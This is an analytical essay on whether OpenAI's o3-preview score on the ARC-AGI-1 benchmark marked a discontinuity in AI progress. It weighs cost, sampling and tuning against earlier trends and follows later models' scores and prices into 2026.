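| From the low and high settings, 30 points per tenfold | 71% | 74% | Over 100% |
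| From the medium and high settings, 18 points per tenfold | 57% | 59% | 75% |
| From the scores on the December 2024 chart, 14 points per tenfold | 49% | 51% | 64% |
| Actual score of o3-preview | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

The December 2024 chart, which Ord used, had o1 scoring between 25% and 32%. ARC Prize's later figures of 20.5% and 35% give a line twice as steep. (I.e. 30 points per tenfold instead of 14, assuming the costs were the same.)

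Under the two flatter extensions, o3-preview scores 19 to 27 points above o1 at the original price and 1 to 12 points above it at o1-pro's price, which is consistent with both of Ord's readings. On the latest price basis, $27, the lead is 17 to 25 points, which nearly supports his first reading again. Under the steepest extension, o3-preview was never clearly ahead, and o1 would have scored almost the same at $27. That extension also gives an impossible score at $201, so the line must bend before that point.

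The o1 scores are too imprecise to show which extension is right. Each has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and extending the steepest line from $1.31 to $27 raises this to about 20 points if the errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, since o1 attempted the same puzzles at each setting, so the figure is probably somewhat lower. The line through the medium and high settings is even less certain, because those two scores are only 4 points apart. A flatter extension is still more plausible than the steepest one, since ARC Prize finds that these curves usually level off.

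The $27 price is also several months newer than o1's. If running such models became cheaper in that time, the comparison slightly favors o3-preview.

o1-pro might have filled the gap between the two models, as it belongs to the o1 family and costs more than o1. Unfortunately its published scores are far apart. In December 2024 Mike Knoop listed it at about 50%, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. His list also has o1-preview at 21%, which is its score on the public puzzles, so the 50% may not be a semi-private score. Chollet and colleagues later reported 23.3% for o1-pro at its low setting, only 3 points above o1 at low. Neither score comes with a cost, so neither can go on the curve. Both are far below 75.7%, though, which is some evidence that o1 with more compute would not have matched o3-preview.

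### Estimating the score of a single sample

Another way to narrow the cost gap is to reduce o3-preview's compute. Its low-compute run combined 6 samples per puzzle, so a single sample would have cost a sixth as much, or about $4.50 (55,800 tokens at $80 per million). That is much closer to o1's $1.31.

ARC Prize didn't publish a single-sample score, but one can extrapolate it from the two runs it did publish. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%:

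$$\frac{87.5 - 75.7}{\log_{10}(1024/6)} = \frac{11.8}{2.23} \approx 5.3 \text{ points per tenfold increase in cost}$$

Going down from 6 samples to 1 is a step of $\log_{10} 6 \approx 0.78$, so a straight line predicts

$$75.7 - 5.3 \times 0.78 \approx 71.6\%$$

An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted to the same two scores instead predicts 70.1%. A single sample would therefore have scored roughly 70% to 72%.

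The estimate of 70% to 72% assumes that each doubling of samples adds as much to the score between 1 and 6 samples as between 6 and 1,024, and that a single sample would be as long as those in the two runs. The length is a safe assumption, since tokens per sample were almost identical in both runs. The rate is more doubtful. If o3-preview's answers came from a vote, and voting stopped helping at around 100 samples, as Brown and colleagues found on their mathematics problems, then the whole gain came between 6 and 100 samples. Each doubling in that range would have added almost twice as much, and the single-sample score would be about 68%. A single sample also gives only one answer, although the rules allow two attempts, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

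The extrapolated score also has sampling error, because both runs used only 100 puzzles. Its standard error is about 6 points, so the score could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 83%.

Even so, this comparison is more favourable to o3-preview than the one at $27. At $4.50, the three extensions of o1's curve give 51%, 45% and 40%, all well below 70%. For o3-preview to have been on even the steepest of these lines, going from 1 sample to 6 would have had to add about 25 points to its score, whereas the next 171-fold increase in samples added 12. o1's curve also has to be extended much less, because a single o3-preview sample used only about 2.5 times as many tokens as o1 did at its high setting, while the full low-compute run used 15 times as many.

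This conclusion is weaker if o3-preview is priced at o1-pro rates. A single sample would then cost about $33. At that cost, the steepest extension of o1's curve reaches 77%, and the extension through the medium and high settings reaches 61%. To reject the conclusion on this basis, one would have to believe both that an o3-preview token cost ten times as much as an o1 token and that o1's curve hardly flattened before 77%.

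o3-preview's score rose by only 5 points per tenfold increase in cost, compared with 30 for o1, so its slope is no sign of a steeper curve. But o1's slope measures the effect of longer reasoning, while o3-preview's measures the effect of more samples. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) confirms that these were separate controls, since OpenAI had the testers set a number of samples in addition to the usual reasoning effort. o3-preview was also much closer to 100%, where any curve flattens. If it improved on o1, it either reached the same scores at lower cost or had a higher ceiling, and we can't tell which without a test of o1 at higher cost.

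### The released o3 as a control

All of these estimates compare a model tuned on ARC with one that was not. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is the closest to a control. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely because the public puzzles are widely available online. The released o3 also had less inference compute available than o3-preview.

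Its scores on the semi-private set are these, with o1 and o3-preview for comparison:

| Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 20.5% | $0.43 |
| o1, medium | 31% | $0.79 |
| o1, high | 35% | $1.31 |
| Released o3, low (April 2025) | 41% | Not reported |
| Released o3, medium (April 2025) | 53% | Not reported |
| Released o3, high (June 2025) | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| o3-pro, high (June 2025) | 59.3% | $4.16 |
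| o3-preview, 1 sample (extrapolated) | 70% to 72% | $4.50 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |

In April ARC Prize had no usable score for the high setting. The model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, getting 82% of those right, and timed out or failed to respond on the rest. The 82% can't be fairly compared with o3-preview's 75.7% because it comes from an easy subset. ARC Prize found that answers returned sooner were more often correct, and that lower-compute models were less likely to solve the puzzles that the high setting left unanswered. It warned against using the 82% figure and expected a full test to lower it. In June it reported 60.8%, over 20 points lower. Counting every missing answer in April as wrong would have given a score of about 30%, which is far too low.

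The same problem slightly affects the medium setting, where the model returned 93 answers and ARC Prize counted the other 7 as wrong. If the model had solved all 7, its score would have been 60%.

The released o3 shows that much of the improvement over o1 did not depend on ARC tuning or large numbers of samples. In reply to the claim that the released model kept most of o3-preview's new capability, Ord calculated that it kept about half the gain. At medium, o3 scored 22 points above o1's 30.7%, compared with 45 points above for o3-preview. The June score raises the share to about two thirds. Ord was more impressed by how much cheaper the released model was.

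The June result allows the first comparison without extrapolation. At $0.50 per puzzle, o3 scored 60.8%, while o1's curve gives about 23%. The 38-point gap is far larger than sampling error.

But part of this lead comes from a price cut. In April, ARC Prize reported that o3 at medium cost $2.52 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor benchmark. In June, it reported $0.83 for o3 at high on the same benchmark, although a higher setting normally uses more tokens. OpenAI must therefore have cut the price at least threefold. At the old price, o3 at high would have cost at least $1.50 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, or $2.50 if the cut was fivefold. Extending o1's curve to these costs gives a score between 36% and 43%, depending on the cost and the slope. That leaves o3 ahead by 17 to 25 points, and this comparison extends o1's curve by at most a factor of two.

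o3-pro cost more than eight times as much as o3 and scored about the same, so whatever OpenAI did with the additional compute didn't help on these puzzles. It is useful as a comparison with o3-preview, however, because ARC Prize now uses its price for o3-preview's tokens. At almost the same cost, o3-pro scored 59.3% and a single o3-preview sample would have scored roughly 70% to 72%. The difference of 11 to 13 points could be due to ARC tuning, but with standard errors of 5 and 6 points on the two scores it could also be chance.

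The released o3 is an imperfect control for the effect of ARC tuning because it differs from o3-preview in other ways. Unlike o3-preview, it accepts images, and OpenAI fine-tuned it for chat and other products. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had to make major reductions to o3-preview for the chat version. OpenAI had not commented on this. If the report is correct, the released model may have scored lower for reasons unrelated to ARC tuning.

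### Tuning, sampling, reinforcement learning and price

o3-preview's ARC tuning covered about 300 puzzles from the public training set. Ord wrote that they came from the public *test* set, which would be more serious because those puzzles are closer in difficulty to the hidden ones, but ARC Prize reported the training set at the time. Training on these puzzles did not break any rule, and the MIT and Cornell team had gone much further with its artificial ones. It does make the comparison with o1 unequal. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published a score for o3-preview without the tuning, so nobody outside OpenAI can measure its effect directly.

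Reinforcement learning is another likely source of the gain. Developers have a reasoning model attempt problems, then reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Ord estimates that o3 had about ten times as much of this training as o1. On OpenAI's chart of score against tokens, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. If the same ratio held on ARC-AGI-1, it would add about 14 points at equal cost.

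But reinforcement learning also enables a model to make use of much longer answers, which make each use more expensive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects in Anthropic's models. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the earlier model fell below that curve at the same number of tokens. He attributed this gap to the direct effect of reinforcement learning, and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

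On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the direct effect was 6 points and longer answers added 28, so 82% of the gain came from length. Length accounted for 63% of the gain on a set of graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics competition. These figures cover one pair of models from one company, and none comes from ARC puzzles.

One can apply a rough version of this method to the 41-point gap between o1 at its high setting and the low-compute o3-preview run. Counting tokens instead of dollars keeps price out of the comparison.

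| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning in each sample | 7 to 12 points | From 22,000 to 55,800 tokens at o1's slope |
| 6 samples instead of 1 | 4 to 8 points | Extrapolation from the two o3-preview runs |
| ARC tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to the model | 21 to 29 points | What is left over |

More inference compute thus accounts for perhaps a third of the gain, and at most about half. This is a much smaller share than Ord found for the Claude models, but he was comparing a reasoning model with one that had not been trained to reason. o1 already used long chains of thought, so o3 had less to gain from lengthening them.

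The remaining 21 to 29 points are harder to divide. ARC tuning might account for up to half of them, judging by the gap of about 10 points between a single o3-preview sample and the released o3 at high. But that gap also includes the changes OpenAI made for the released product, any difference in the length of the answers, and a sampling error of almost 8 points. Further training after December may also have improved the released model, in which case the gap understates the effect of tuning. Ord notes a similar problem with comparing generations of reasoning models. Outsiders see only the finished models, which include every other improvement the company made, so they can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

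The price cut changes the costs but not the scores, so it matters for the claim that o3 became more efficient. Redwood Research argues that a gain doesn't come from inference scaling if the new model achieves it at the same low fraction of what a person costs. At $0.50 per puzzle, o3 cost less than o1 at its high setting and 10% to 25% of what a person costs, so by this criterion its gain came from a better model. Before the price cut, o3 probably cost more than o1. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI found a cheaper way to run the model or accepted a smaller profit on each token.

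Three more tests would have resolved most of this: o3-preview with a single sample, o3-preview without ARC tuning, and o1 with about 20 samples per puzzle. Only OpenAI could have provided the untuned model. The o1 test would have cost about $2,600 for the whole semi-private set, roughly the same as the low-compute run and well within ARC Prize's limit of $10,000.

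## Deciding whether the jump was a discontinuity

More inference compute explains perhaps a third of o3-preview's 41-point lead over o1, and ARC tuning and a better model explain the rest. That split doesn't settle whether o3 broke with the earlier trend, because the answer also depends on how fast scores had been rising before. Deciding requires a rule, preferably one that predates the result. By December 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had developed such a rule for a study of historical technologies.

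### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that actually passed:

$$D = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier rate per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

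AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, calling it "substantial" if it is at least 10 years and "large" if it is at least 100. The calculation needs at least two earlier data points, each the best result known at its date. The researcher chooses a period and calculates the average rate between its first and last points, assuming either linear or exponential progress. If progress speeds up, AI Impacts switches to the faster rate only after two unusually fast steps in a row.

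A new point will often miss a trend line drawn through sparse or noisy data, so AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, lists ten events that produced a robust discontinuity equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones. The group looked for abrupt cases, so these counts don't show how common discontinuities are.

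### Raw scores

Chollet called the o3 result a step change because language models had needed four years to get from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 5%. That is 1.25 points a year. At that rate, getting from 5% to o3-preview's 75.7% would have taken

$$\frac{75.7 - 5}{1.25} \approx 57 \text{ years}$$

and it took about half a year. The discontinuity is therefore about 56 years, far above the ten-year threshold. It could not have reached 100 years, because even a perfect score would have represented only 76 years of progress.

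The 56-year figure depends heavily on a handful of puzzles. GPT-4o's 5% has a standard error of about 2 points. A score one standard error higher would give 38 years, and one standard error lower would give 103. The calculation also mixes puzzle sets. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3's 0% comes from the public evaluation set. GPT-4o scored 9% on that set and o3-preview scored 82.8%, which gives 32 years.

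Using GPT-4o as the last point before o3 is a bigger problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already beaten it in June 2024, scoring 14%, and by 20 December the best language model was o1. The table shows how the discontinuity depends on which earlier series is used. Its last row uses the best systems of any kind on the semi-private set, starting with the program that won the 2020 Kaggle competition. That program solved 17% of these puzzles when ARC Prize ran it in 2024.

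| Earlier series | Earlier rate (points a year) | Discontinuity at 75.7% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (0%, 2020) to GPT-4o (5%, 2024) | 1.25 | 56 years |
| GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (14%, June 2024) | 3.5 | 17 years |
| GPT-3 to o1, high (35%, December 2024) | 7.8 | 5 years |
| o1-preview (18%, September 2024) to o1, high | 74 | 6 months |
| 2020 Kaggle winner (17%) to Berman (53.6%, December 2024) | 8.1 | 2.7 years |

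Using the high-compute score of 87.5% raises all of these figures but moves none of them across a threshold.

Only the two series that end in June 2024 put o3-preview more than ten years ahead of the trend, and both leave out o1, which OpenAI had released 15 days before it announced o3. One could defend leaving it out by treating all models trained to reason at length as one new kind of system and the whole change from the older kind as one jump, although that change took six months and came in at least three steps. When each model is measured from the best language model before it, o1-preview is about 1 year ahead of the trend, o1 about 4 and o3-preview about 5.

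The six-month figure deserves little weight, because two scores 12 weeks apart are barely enough to establish a trend. The series of best systems is more reliable, and the competition scores on the private set support it. Those scores rose from 20% in 2020 to 55.5% in November 2024, which puts o3-preview 2.4 years ahead of the trend. Before the 2024 competition they had reached only 33%, and at that slower rate o3-preview is 6 years ahead.

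However, no score on ARC-AGI-1 could have counted as a discontinuity against that series, because at 8.1 points a year even a perfect score would have been less than 6 years ahead of Berman's 53.6%. A percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the odds of solving a puzzle (puzzles solved divided by puzzles missed), which have no upper limit. The odds rose from 0.20 in 2020 to 1.16 for Berman's system, or by 47% a year. At that rate, o3-preview's odds of 3.1 at low compute and 7 at high compute were 2.6 and 4.7 years ahead. Neither result was a discontinuity on this scale, though a score above 98% would have passed the ten-year threshold.

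### Ord's five years

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord also put the o3 result in terms of years, but he started from cost. The high-compute run used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 at its low setting, and at about $3,000 per puzzle it cost 1,000 times as much as a person. Ord took two rates from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year, and computation itself gets about 1.4 times cheaper. Together they cut costs roughly fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction takes

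$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Ord concluded that the run previewed what the same money should buy in 2030, after five years of progress. In his view, people were mistaken to credit the gain to the three months since o1-preview.

The five years apply only to the high-compute run. For the low-compute run, which produced the 75.7%, the same conversion gives two to four years, depending on the price basis:

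| Price basis | Low-compute run, cost relative to o1 at high | Years | High-compute run, cost relative to o1 at high | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's rate | 15 times | 2.0 | 2,600 times | 5.7 |
| o3-pro's price | 21 times | 2.2 | 3,500 times | 5.9 |
| o1-pro's price | 153 times | 3.6 | 26,000 times | 7.3 |

Ord noted that Epoch's threefold figure describes training algorithms, and that inference might improve faster or more slowly. Algorithmic progress could also run out, although he guessed that more than a thousandfold improvement remained. His best guess was that AI systems would score above 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

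The conversion measures how long it will take for the same result to cost what o1 or a person costs today. It is not a discontinuity score, because it doesn't use ARC scores. Ord would have arrived at five years whether o3-preview had scored 40% or 100%. It also runs in the opposite direction from AI Impacts' scale, where more years mean a bigger discontinuity. If the run had cost a million times as much as o1, the conversion would give ten years, even though the advance would have been less impressive.

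Reading the five years as evidence that o3-preview was on trend requires assuming that o1 would have reached about the same score with 1,000 times the compute. Nobody had tested that, and Ord himself thought the two models probably followed different curves.

A proper discontinuity score for cost would compare the cheapest way of reaching a given score before and after:

$$D = \frac{\ln\,(C_{\text{old}} / C_{\text{new}})}{\ln 4} - \text{years since the last value}$$

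Here $C_{\text{old}}$ is the lowest cost at which an earlier system reached the score, $C_{\text{new}}$ is the new system's cost, and 4 is the factor by which costs fall each year, according to Ord. A ten-year discontinuity requires the new system to be about a million times cheaper ($4^{10}$).

### Verdicts on score and cost

AI Impacts points out that there are many ways to measure progress in any area of technology. Whether o3-preview was a discontinuity could depend on the measure, and four measures matter most. "No data" marks entries that nobody could have filled in from the results available in December 2024.

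| Question | Best earlier result | o3-preview | Earlier rate | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at any cost | 53.6% | 87.5% | 8.1 points a year | 4 years, below the threshold |
| Best score for at most $3,000 for the whole set | 53.6% for $2,900 | 75.7% for $2,680 | 8.1 points a year | 3 years, below the threshold |
| Score at about $1 per puzzle | 55.5% at $0.10 (private set) | No data | 7.9 points a year | No data |
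| Cost of scoring 75% | No data | $27 per puzzle | No data | No data |

The fixed-budget comparison is the most informative because it needs no extrapolation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a cost of $2,900 for Berman's entry, almost the same as the cost of o3-preview's low-compute run at o3-pro's price. The two results came two days apart on the same 100 puzzles, and o3-preview scored 22 points higher, which a larger budget can't explain.

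This comparison has two weaknesses. The March 2025 estimate, which uses o1-pro's price, puts the low-compute run at $20,100, so under that estimate o3-preview would have had no result within the budget. It is also unclear from the leaderboard whether Berman's $2,900 includes the 400 public puzzles. If it does, he paid about $6 per puzzle, and o3-preview cost four to five times as much.

The strongest systems at about $1 per puzzle were the competition entries. According to Chollet and colleagues, each could use about $10 of computing time for the whole private set, or 10 cents per puzzle, excluding training costs. MindsAI scored 55.5% under that limit, while o1 scored 35% at $1.31 per puzzle. OpenAI would have had trouble testing o3-preview at about $1 per puzzle, because a single sample cost at least $3.35 even at o1's rate.

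No older system had scored 75%, so there is no earlier cost of reaching that score to compare with o3-preview's. At a target of 50%, o3-preview was more expensive than its predecessors. Competition entries had already passed that score for $10, whereas one sample on each of the 100 puzzles would have cost o3-preview more than $300. Any large discontinuity in cost must therefore be at scores that older systems had not reached, and whether there was one depends on whether those systems could have reached such scores at all.

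### Could older systems have reached the score at any price?

In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." If older systems level off below 75%, no finite budget would let them match o3-preview, so $C_{\text{old}}$ is infinite. Adjusting for cost could then show how much users paid for o3-preview's results, but it couldn't remove the jump.

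There is some evidence of such a ceiling. In its April 2025 analysis of the released o3, ARC Prize wrote that systems using a single chain of thought cluster around a ceiling of 30%, and that scaling up earlier models would not easily explain o3's 53% at its medium setting. But o1's score still rose from 31% at medium to 35% at high. o1-pro, which uses more compute, scored about 50% in the list Interconnects reported, though possibly on the easier public puzzles. Systems may cluster near 30% only because few testers have paid for more compute.

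The 2024 competition provides better evidence. Entries on the public leaderboard could spend up to $10,000, about 1,000 times as much as entries on Kaggle, yet the best scores were nearly the same, at 53.6% and 55.5% respectively. Chollet and colleagues inferred that massive compute might not be necessary to beat the benchmark. One could equally infer that, before o3, spending more did little by itself to raise scores. But the entries on the two leaderboards used different methods and were tested on different puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how 1,000 times the budget would affect a single system.

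Greenblatt's experiment does show something of this kind, because GPT-4o's score kept rising with the logarithm of the number of programs it wrote. From this pattern, Chollet and colleagues estimated that a similar method would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, costing several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They made this estimate in the same month as Chollet's remark about GPT-4.

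The two statements are compatible if "GPT-4" means the model answering by itself, without the filter that made further attempts useful in Greenblatt's experiment. Berman, who also used such a filter, began *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* by wondering whether existing models might already have the necessary ability and only need enough prodding. The ceiling is plausible for older models alone, but the best systems before o3 combined models with search.

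AI Impacts sometimes uses bounds when data is missing. For example, it lacked a full trend for ship sizes but used Royal Navy figures to argue that the steamship *Great Eastern* was very likely a discontinuity. The estimate of 100 million programs could similarly be used to bound the cost of reaching a given score.

If "several million dollars" means $3 million, o3-preview's high-compute run scored slightly higher than the search for about a seventh of the cost, with o3-preview priced at o3-pro's rates. That is a discontinuity of 1.4 years. The search might actually cost much more. The community leaderboard lists Greenblatt's entry at $40,000 for 43%, though the $40,000 is doubtful because it is four times the leaderboard's limit. At the same rate, 100 million programs per puzzle would cost $2 billion if he used 2,048 per puzzle, or $500 million if he used 8,000. Even at $2 billion, the discontinuity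 is only 6 years.

The low-compute run comes closer to the threshold. A straight line on a logarithmic axis from 43% at 2,048 programs to 85% at 100 million rises 9 points for each tenfold increase in programs, and reaches 75.7% at about 9 million. At the two rates above, searching that many programs would cost between $275,000 and $180 million, compared with $2,680 for o3-preview. This gives a discontinuity of 3 to 8 years if costs fall fourfold a year, or up to 10 years if they fall threefold.

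These bounds assume that a pattern Greenblatt observed over a few thousand programs would continue for more than 10,000 times as many. When ARC Prize discussed the pattern in September 2024, it said that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of compute as long as the search has an external check that contains the answer. The example grids of an ARC puzzle contain only part of the answer. Among 100 million programs, many wrong ones would fit three examples by chance, and the solver would still have to choose two answers. Accuracy might therefore level off because the examples don't rule out enough wrong programs, even if GPT-4o eventually wrote a correct program for every puzzle.

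ARC Prize's other statements differ on whether brute-force search could solve the benchmark. When it opened the public leaderboard in 2024, ARC Prize wrote that solving the benchmark this way "wouldn't even be that expensive" for someone with a data centre. Six months later, Chollet and colleagues wrote that such a search is complete in theory but can't scale to complex programs, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. The best single entry of this type had reached 40%.

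An ensemble of Kaggle entries solved 81% of the private set, beating the low-compute run with programs that used little compute. That figure probably counts every puzzle that at least one entry solved, so it may not contradict the ceiling. Chollet and colleagues calculate their 49% figure for the 2020 entries that way. The 2024 competition had 17,789 entries, and a few of them will solve a puzzle by luck. The organisers had also reported around 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles over the years, which gave teams a chance to fit their programs to them. The 81% therefore doesn't show that any one system could have picked the right program for each puzzle.

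It remains unproven that older systems could not have scored 75% however much was spent on them. If they couldn't, the jump was infinite when measured by the cost of scoring 75%. The jumps in the best score at any cost and the best score within a budget would be the same either way, because those measures depend on what earlier systems actually achieved.

### Whether o3's score reflects search

Pfister and Jud interpret the amount of computation differently. They think o3 succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of operations. They argue that this approach can work because all ARC puzzles have the same underlying structure. A small, finite set of operations can express every rule, each puzzle has exactly one correct answer, and a solver can test a candidate rule on the examples before submitting anything. They note that o3's result was possible only because the organisers had waived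 the competition's compute limits.

Pfister and Jud's description fits program search better than it fits o3-preview. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle, and 1,018 further attempts added only 12 points. If it tried large numbers of rules, it must have done so within the roughly 56,000 tokens of reasoning in each attempt. Pfister and Jud rely on Chollet's speculation that o3 searches through possible chains of thought. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought o1 and o3 might simply be one language model writing out its reasoning. Mitchell herself first called the method brute force but came to prefer "heuristic search", because the model's training guides which ideas it tries.

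Even if Pfister and Jud are right, their argument doesn't change the size of the jump. AI Impacts' criterion applies to a measured quantity, whatever mechanism produced it, so a better search method can cause a discontinuity. The argument matters more for predicting performance on other tasks. Many real problems allow only one or a few attempts. Pfister and Jud give the example of a coffee machine, where pressing the wrong buttons spoils the drink. A system that depends on testing its answers in advance could make a large jump on ARC-AGI-1 and a much smaller one on such tasks.

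### Results that only a large budget can buy

One might object that cost is irrelevant because no system had scored 87.5% before o3 did in December 2024. ARC Prize had written "Existence proofs are powerful!" about the public leaderboard six months earlier. In the o3 announcement, Chollet admitted that paying a person was still cheaper, but he expected costs to fall quickly and advised readers to plan for that.

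Ord could accept most of this, since he too expected the capability to become affordable, after a five-year wait. He disagreed about the rate of progress. The best score at any price is the right measure of whether a machine can solve these puzzles at all. It is misleading for predicting the next few years, because part of the gain came from a one-time increase in spending. Increasing spending again by the same factor as between the two runs would bring the price to nearly $800,000 per puzzle.

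The any-cost comparison is also lopsided, because nobody had given the older methods a comparable budget. The high-compute run cost 157 times as much as Berman's entry. If Berman's method had gained 9 points per tenfold increase in cost, as the estimate for Greenblatt's method implies, it would have scored about 73% at the same cost as the high-compute run. This is only a rough guess, because the 9-point figure comes from a different model and a simpler search. The remaining gap of 14 points would equal less than 2 years of progress at the earlier rate, compared with 4 years for the full gap. This suggests that the larger budget added about as many points to the high-compute result as the better system added to the low-compute result, which was achieved at Berman's price.

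### All-or-nothing scoring

An ARC answer with one wrong cell scores zero, and this kind of rule can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a puzzle's output grid has 100 cells and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model then solves the puzzle with probability $p^{100}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 97% and 74% when $p$ is 99.7%. Reducing the error per cell from 3% to 0.3% could account for nearly all of the gap between GPT-4o's score and o3-preview's.

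Errors on real puzzles aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the rule gets many cells wrong at once. The same arithmetic is more realistic for a chain of reasoning where every step must be right. Either way, the distortion is worst near 0%, where a model can improve a lot before it solves its first puzzle. GPT-4o may have been much closer to solving ARC puzzles than GPT-3, even though their scores differ by only 5 points. If so, the rate of 1.25 points a year is too low and the 56-year discontinuity is too large. Berman's 53.6% and o3-preview's 75.7% are both far from zero, so that comparison is probably distorted much less.

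Giving partial credit for correct cells would create a different distortion. When a puzzle's rule changes only a few cells, a program that returns the input grid unchanged gets most of the answer right without finding the rule. A fairer measure would have to credit only the cells that the rule changes. ARC Prize published o3-preview's answers from the high-compute test, so anyone could calculate this score for o3-preview. But calculating a trend would also require the wrong grids that GPT-3 and GPT-4o produced.

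## Testing the verdict against later prices

In January 2025, Ord's best guess was that AI systems would take years, but less than six, to beat 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at human-level cost. By most estimates of what a person costs, it took about one year. Between the o3 test and February 2026, the cost of such a score fell more than a thousandfold. If it had fallen fourfold a year, as Ord had assumed, the total drop would have been about fivefold.

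By 2026, the high-compute run's result could be had for far less money, whereas Ord had argued that the run showed what the same money should buy in 2030. This weakens the case for discounting the result because of the run's price, provided the fall in cost is real. Some of the fall comes from the choice of price basis, some from an unnecessarily expensive starting point, and some perhaps from training on similar puzzles.

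### Scores and costs since o3-preview

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | Released o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 66.7% | $1.01 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | $0.12 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| 2025 | Pang's program library | 77.1% | $3.97 |
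| 2025 | Berman's second system | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, high | 72.8% | $0.67 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| By March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | Not listed |
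| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | Not listed |

Most of the figures from July 2025 to February 2026 come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, as reproduced by Vahdati and colleagues. The GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini results come from The Decoder, the GPT-5.1 results from Aigazine, a small news site, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro figures from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The scores from June 2026 on come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list costs.

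Some of the costs are estimates. According to a note on its leaderboard, ARC Prize priced one unreleased model at Gemini 3 Pro's rates, much as it had used other models' prices for o3-preview.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have almost stopped rising. Ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%. Their models may all fail on the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles allow more than one reasonable answer. More reasoning doesn't help. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% at both reasoning settings tested, although the higher setting raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 88.3% to 90.4%. The main thing that can still improve on ARC-AGI-1 is the cost of a given score.

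### When AI became cheaper than a person

GPT-5.2 Pro was the first system in the table to score above 88%, but at $11.64 it cost more than twice ARC Prize's $5 estimate for a person. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88. That is less than ARC Prize's $5 and Ord's $3, and just under the $2 to $5 range that fits the payments in the experiment by LeGris and colleagues. By all three estimates, AI passed Ord's mark no later than February 2026, about 13 months after his forecast.

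The lowest estimate, $0.30 to $0.60, moves the date only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52, was below the upper end of that range by March 2026. No system in the table beats 88% for less than $0.30. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost $0.17 but scored 84.7%. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described GPT-5.6 as scoring over 90% at a "negligible" cost per puzzle, so AI may have beaten 88% for less than $0.30 by then.

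Sampling error has little effect on this conclusion. With 100 puzzles, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so Opus 4.6 might have beaten 88% by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98% is too far above 88% to be explained by luck.

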